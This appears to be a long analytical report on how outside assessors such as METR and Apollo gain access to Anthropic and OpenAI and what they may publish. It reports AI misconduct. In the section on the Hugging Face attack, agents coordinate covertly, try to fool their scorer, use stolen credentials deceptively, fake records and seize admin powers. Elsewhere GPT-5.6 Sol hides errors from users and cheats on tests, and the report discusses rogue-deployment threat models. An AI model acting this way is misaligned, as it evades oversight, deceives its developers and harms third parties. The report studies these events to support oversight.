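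METR's review took almost ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A small METR team received the full draft of the risk report, including passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, and could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also shared a critical review by one of its own teams, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

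METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one, and why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities. Another was that METR could get roughly the same performance from the model as Anthropic's researchers could. METR asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its own employees, some of whom would presumably notice a false answer.

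As a further check, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. The method is good, but one volunteer is weak evidence about a company of that size.

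The follow-up questions produced the best evidence that this sort of access is worth having. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Questioning the model would not have settled the point as directly.

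METR eventually agreed that the risk was low. Its earlier draft had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. But METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into one model than another. It considered those estimates important to its conclusion, so the conclusion rested partly on trusting them.

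Later reviews used a similar method. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again received the unredacted text and other material. In May it was much harsher about Anthropic's claims on automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and its questions were too coarse, and because earlier METR research had shown that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. An assessor can find flaws like these by reading carefully, without access to the model.

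Document reviews vary a good deal in depth. As late as October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on one internal document and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for evaluators.

### Four developers in one assessment

The 2025 review covered two models from one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and all four shared their most capable internal models for the study. The change of subject is sensible because a developer may run its most capable model on its own systems for months before any customer sees it.

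METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR could read the models' raw reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR also drew on its own tests, published research and the results of its attacks on Anthropic's monitoring system. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details it could use in the public report.

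METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. In a June 2026 progress report, METR said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

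On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the model access that METR describes would count as black-box, because METR saw the models' outputs and reasoning but apparently not their internals. The information it got from the companies was far richer than AL1 requires. The assessment was valuable largely because METR could compare what the models did in tests with what the companies knew about their use. This suggests that moving up a level on every measure at once isn't always the best use of a developer's willingness to cooperate.

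The assessment had weaknesses that more model access wouldn't have fixed. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether companies other than the four participants started and then left. The results also became outdated quickly. METR published them on 19 May, two months after the period they covered, and expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining a rogue deployment in the coming months.

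METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does not seem to have published a second report on all four companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers Anthropic alone. For that study, METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check much less of the reasoning than METR could. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began well before the company's September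 pledge to embed evaluators and was separate from it.

### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some agents given impossible exercises found traces of others in a shared software store and began leaving messages there.

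About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to the agents' efforts to fool the program that scored their work. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check.

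Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They worked as one team on a single investigation, although Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes two testing organisations releasing their own analysis, and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) carries the findings under Redwood's name.

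On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the exercise had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Several of the excluded questions are the ones a customer or regulator would most want answered.

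The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, or records of single agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, with some overlap, which OpenAI had selected by a simple search for agents that used the message board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

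The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't query the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

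There was far too much material for three people to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Even at only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the full set would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 working years. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

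METR acknowledges that some of this analysis was poor. One AI agent missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one of them used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, Sol's account did not make the deception clear. Agents running on Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. However, they could not have examined as much material in six days without AI help, and their account of the main events is more convincing than their individual anecdotes.

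To find out how much was missing, the team randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they held a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the examples the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. The copy of the message board was harder to verify because OpenAI collected it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important but can't rule it out. It had no transcripts from that later break-in, which was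 outside the agreed scope.

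## What can assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see?

In August 2026, METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI for each batch of transcripts they wanted to read. Two months later, six METR staff had Anthropic laptops and could look things up for themselves. The change began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promising embedded assessors as the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day to match him, and spoke of "employee-like access".

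Anthropic said its embedded assessors would be able to watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the company acknowledged in September that there was no standard for what such assessors should see (CNBC, 2026), so each developer and assessor had to negotiate the details.

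The argument for working inside a company is that a test of the finished model misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model could also do damage inside the company before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that an outsider with only the model can't check, such as whether monitors cover every place where the model runs.

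METR described the access it wanted before either chief executive made a promise. On 28 July it published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate AI agents that act against human intentions (METR, 2026). Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The next day, METR agreed to much narrower terms for its own investigation at OpenAI.

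In October METR asked for more access. In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, it said that people running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. An assessor who suspects that a certain reward taught a model to cheat could then train a small model with and without that reward and compare the results. With only transcripts, the assessor would have to guess. Reuters reports that METR also wanted to interview staff in private and to tell the public about any limits on its access.

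### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was sorting outside assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only assessor in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

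METR's six staff have laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, presumably including the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's post as saying that employees may share information with METR's staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. There are exceptions for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

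The exception for architecture could matter because a design that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor, and an assessor would badly want to know about it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries details could leak because the assessors may also work for other companies. METR therefore has to ask for these details again, and Anthropic says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when a question really requires them.

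Because of the same worry about leaks, the rest of METR can't see what the six embedded assessors see. This includes METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that an embedded assessor with a hard question about statistics, for example, can't show the data to a METR statistician outside the team.

Anthropic compares its scheme to the supervision of large banks. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous practices before they harm the public. The comparison explains well why an assessor would want to work inside a frontier developer, which also knows far more about its models than anyone else does.

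But Anthropic itself admits that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, and the differences are large. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a regulator sends examiners into a bank and the bank can't ask them to leave. A bank would also have trouble withholding the design of its riskiest product from its supervisor. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience with the process. METR is freer to publish, though, because it can release its findings subject to limited redactions, while bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

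### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a form of embedding that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

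On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. What each assessor gets depends on the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase.

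Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' attempts to align or control it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

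OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To find out why a model would do this, an assessor needs to know what the model was rewarded for. Apollo will receive code, datasets and records of training runs, including the reasoning and rewards where available, and it can question checkpoints. If one checkpoint leaves such instructions and an earlier one doesn't, Apollo can look at the rewards the model received in between.

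The limits are broad too. Apollo's access covers only the agreed questions and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. An outsider will find it hard to tell which reason applied, because training data that shows a model learning to deceive, for example, will often be commercially sensitive as well.

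METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. METR can question checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's attempts in training and in tests, along with whatever OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within that one run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This access goes further than the summer's agreement over the Hugging Face attack, which excluded training.

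This is still much less than METR asked for. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR would have no right under this agreement to investigate OpenAI's worst incident of the autumn if it involved a model from another run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled what it will cover.

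OpenAI runs a set of alignment evaluations after the main stage of training, and Transluce will judge how good they are and what they miss. Transluce gets selected models, the tests and relevant results, data on how the models behave, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its written arguments that a model is safe enough to use. It can also talk to researchers who know the background. Mowshowitz puts the length of this assessment at six weeks. A further assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. It may reveal more, because even an excellent test is of little use if nobody considers the results before a release.

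Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, to catch and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire promises "deep access" to models and systems, which Mother Jones rightly calls vague. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This work is closer to consulting than to assurance, as financial auditors define those terms, and it probably does the least to inform outsiders of the four agreements.

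### How the terms compare

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams, on company laptops | Selected models, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on the task |
| Documents | Whatever staff would share with a colleague in alignment, apart from customer data, privileged material and architecture | Code, data and technical documents within an agreed scope; from Apollo, OpenAI may withhold some for security or commercial reasons |
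| People | Staff may share information freely, outside the excluded subjects | Apollo speaks to approved contacts; nobody has the internal chat system |
| Time | Apparently open-ended | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Choice of questions | Wide: Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed with OpenAI beforehand; METR sets priorities within one training run |

The last row is less one-sided than it looks, because Apollo's four questions closely follow four claims that it had proposed on 1 October, six weeks before the agreement, in its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo argued that every developer should be able to show, for example, that it had not trained its models to subvert their developer. OpenAI therefore accepted an outsider's questions in this case. But Apollo can't pursue evidence that falls outside the four questions,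 such as signs that OpenAI had broken one of its own safety rules on an unrelated project.

Mowshowitz points out that no assessor at OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR, by contrast, can publish assessments of Anthropic's practices. This may be the most important difference between the two schemes for a customer or a regulator, because written safeguards protect nobody if staff skip them before a launch.

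### Who may talk to whom

Assessors can learn things from staff that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor stopped working for two days, or that a team repeated a test until the model passed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

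At Anthropic, the engineer can tell a METR employee about the monitor. At OpenAI, the company selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. That rule will probably deter the people with the most awkward things to say, since an employee who worries about a manager's decision won't want the company to know about the conversation in advance.

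Von Arx doubts that all the assessors will get even this much contact. It seems to her that only two of the four are allowed to talk to employees at all. None of them can use OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their work. Access would let assessors read conversations that nobody prepared for them and see whom to ask about a problem. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment team in many cases.

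There are legitimate reasons for an approved list. It keeps assessors from taking up the time of hundreds of engineers and limits how many secrets they learn by accident. It also tells employees which conversations are safe to have, and by November OpenAI's staff had good reason to want to know.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three employees OpenAI dismissed in early October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he also worked on the company's response.

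OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust beyond anything described in the letter the three had published. It also said that each had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

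In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He thinks OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

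Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. She still drew the same lesson as the others, and warned colleagues that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or mishandled, or which rules they broke. In a statement to NPR, METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment on the firings. The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.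 That fits what Balesni and Korbak say the company told them. The dispute is over whether the researchers did anything wrong, and whether this was the real reason they were fired.

Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals have probably made its assessors' work harder. Whoever took over as METR's contact will want to know exactly what Korbak did wrong. Without an answer, the safe course is to share less than the rules allow. In their letter, the three asked for clear rules so that no one would have to guess how they could work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The approved list in Apollo's terms makes the rule clearer, but it does so by excluding most of the conversations that the three wanted to protect.

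### Did OpenAI narrow its promise?

In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded assessment is new and has no standard. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learned so that the industry could develop good practice. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

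Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Balesni says the retreat had started by early October. In the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating over this, given Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI's four agreements differ so much, but not why they all fall short of employee-like access. Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR laptops a month earlier. Altman's phrase also provided a rough standard, since an employee can read the company's chat and talk to a colleague in another team without asking permission.

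OpenAI has a stronger case on the depth of access. METR will search the records of the company's largest training run, which few ordinary employees would expect to do. Those records may be more useful than a Slack account for answering a well-defined question about how a model learned to misbehave. But employee-like access is meant to be broad, so that an assessor can find problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. The critics are right that the access OpenAI has given is much narrower than its chief executive promised.

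Their complaint would be much weaker if the next round of agreements gave assessors access to the chat system and let them approach staff directly. OpenAI's caution is easier to excuse in a first pilot than it would be in a third.

### Six people in a company of thousands

Anthropic's terms raise a different problem because they give METR's six-person team access to almost everything, which is more than six people can read. Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In his experience of security audits, small teams find real faults in the areas they have time to reach and learn nothing about the rest. METR's team will also have to keep up with new internal reviews, incident reports and test results while it designs its own tests.

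Anthropic's July search of 141,006 cyber test runs found problems in six. An assessor picking runs at random would have to read about 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. This is because the chance of missing all six after reading a fraction *f* of the runs is about (1 − *f*)⁶, which falls to 5% only when *f* reaches 0.39. At 20 minutes a run, the reading would take six people about a year and a half of full-time work.

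In practice, an assessor could have AI systems do most of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI in August, and accept that they will make mistakes. Alternatively, an employee could tell the assessor where to look. A five-minute conversation with the engineer who set up the tests might save months of reading. Limits on contact with staff, such as OpenAI's approved list, therefore hinder a small team more than they would an accounting firm with 200 people on the job.

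Narrow questions also suit small teams, which some criticism of OpenAI's agreements overlooks. A few Transluce researchers could plausibly examine OpenAI's finite set of alignment evaluations properly in six weeks, while METR's wider task at Anthropic could easily occupy six people for years. Even a team that can ask anything has to leave most questions unexamined, and readers of its reports need to know which ones. The disadvantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that the company helped decide what to leave out before the assessors had seen the evidence.

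Assessors are scarce, which makes the obvious remedy of adding more difficult. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so its team at Anthropic already accounts for more than a tenth of them, and it has work to do at OpenAI too. Money is less of an obstacle than it was. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Hiring will be harder than raising money, because METR needs people who understand frontier models well enough to question their developers, and the developers, which already employ thousands of staff, want the same people.

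Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it admits more assessors as its models become more capable, which is a sensible test that outsiders can check. Until Anthropic admits more, a report from the six assessors is good evidence about the subjects they examined but weak evidence that nothing is wrong elsewhere.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers do not seem to have a comparable arrangement. NPR reports that executives of Google, Meta and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed the White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An assessor could meet that description without working inside the company. Google and Meta had already gone somewhat further by taking part in METR's spring study of four developers.

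These companies still do most of the testing themselves. Google DeepMind runs automated tests on its Gemini models and has specialist teams attack them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published on the day OpenAI announced its agreements. Such teams may be very good, but they report to the company whose models they test.

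By late November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to have changed its terms. Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, and had said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once its review of the weapons chapter was finished. At OpenAI, the next changes might come in the scope of METR's second assessment and the access that Transluce would get in early 2027.

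## Who decides what an assessor may publish?

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. The public got a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could cut sensitive information from that summary, and that the two assessors had no right to disclose the cuts on their own. Readers of the summary know that the monitor had several flaws but can't judge how serious the full report's findings were.

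An assessor can publish only what its contract allows, so others may learn less about a company than the assessor does. Publication terms vary widely, even between projects at the same company.

### What each kind of term lets a reader infer

A non-disclosure agreement requires an assessor to keep what it learns secret. If nothing else in the contract allows publication, outsiders can infer nothing from the assessor's silence, because the assessor would have to stay silent whatever it found. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under these terms. It explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

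Under prior approval, the assessor can publish once the company has agreed to the text. Readers cannot tell which sentences the company refused.

A redaction right usually lets a company remove only particular facts, such as trade secrets, from an assessor's report. The assessor still decides what to conclude and when to publish, but readers may not see the evidence for the conclusions.

Some assessors can also disclose that the company made cuts, and whether those cuts mattered. METR does this in a "redaction summary statement" at the top of a report. Suppose assessors carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. If companies delete half of those problems without a trace, 90 reports look clean, but 10 of them hide a problem. If assessors can say when they had to leave out something important, readers still don't learn what was wrong in those 10 cases, but they can trust the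 other 80. The statement doesn't prove that a company hid bad news, because an assessor would have to say the same about an important but innocent trade secret.

Attestation means that the company formally confirms a fact before the assessor can publish it. It matters most for what employees say in conversation. Readers can hold the company to a fact it has confirmed. If the company refuses to confirm one, readers can learn from the refusal only if the assessor is free to report it.

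### From approval to notice

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. In a footnote, it described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight they could rely on.

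OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly, since METR published findings that few companies would choose to publicise. METR reported that it had caught Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. If METR counted cheating as failure, Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, but if METR counted it as success, the figure rose above 270 hours. Still, METR's reassuring conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other models rested partly on test scores OpenAI had shared with it. If METR had drawn an alarming conclusion from unpublished scores, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it.

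OpenAI says it reviews its testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. That is broader than METR's informal understanding, and a company can dispute the accuracy of almost any unwelcome claim. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require its written approval before publication. They treat the contract's terms as confidential, along with anything an assessor produces using a model that is not yet publicly available. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most findings would be out of date.

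The cuts under these terms have sometimes been minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. METR's report on gpt-oss went through a similar review, and METR (2025) still told readers that OpenAI had withheld its risk thresholds and the reasoning behind them.

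Under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Mowshowitz. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the public presumably wouldn't find out until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

Apollo Research has better terms. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

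The attestation rule applies to what Apollo hears from staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the training records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing formal confirmations, according to a story carried by Boise State Public Radio.

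Some check of this kind is sensible because the engineer may have misunderstood the run. But readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether the claim was wrong, secret or embarrassing. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the arrangements as a whole make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

METR got better terms from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack than for the monitoring exercise, although the two projects overlapped in late July and August. In the published investigation, METR could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted, so OpenAI was evidently able to accept disclosure of its redactions when it wanted to. The terms may have differed because the monitoring report described ways to defeat a security system still in use.

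For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR needed the four participating companies' permission to publish non-public facts, but the companies had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could also have their information removed or anonymised. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note, so a statement that reports no redactions doesn't mean that the company removed nothing.

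METR's terms at Anthropic leave it the most freedom over its conclusions. They have also produced the heaviest known cuts to its evidence.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and published a redacted version.

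Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR said Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German version of METR's text.

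METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A ban like Transluce's on reporting results from internal models would have hidden much of the acceleration.

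METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers and seldom worked fully on its own.

According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. If a company's staff really did 12 times as much useful work, one might expect it to progress much more than twice as fast, unless something else was holding it back.

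METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. METR also listed reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. For example, Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check.

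To show readers where the gaps were, METR included a table of important evidence that it could or couldn't discuss. It said that the table and its other explanations covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing the secret. The main gaps are easiest to see beside what METR did publish:

| Question | What METR could tell the public | What Anthropic withheld |
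|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | About twice the earlier rate, with wide uncertainty | Some more detailed estimates |
| What is causing it? | Mostly the use of AI in research | Exactly what drives the speed-up |
| What might slow it down? | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| What did METR examine? | A summary list, including test scores, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews | The detailed description of the data |

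METR said that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as its honesty in reporting it.

### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

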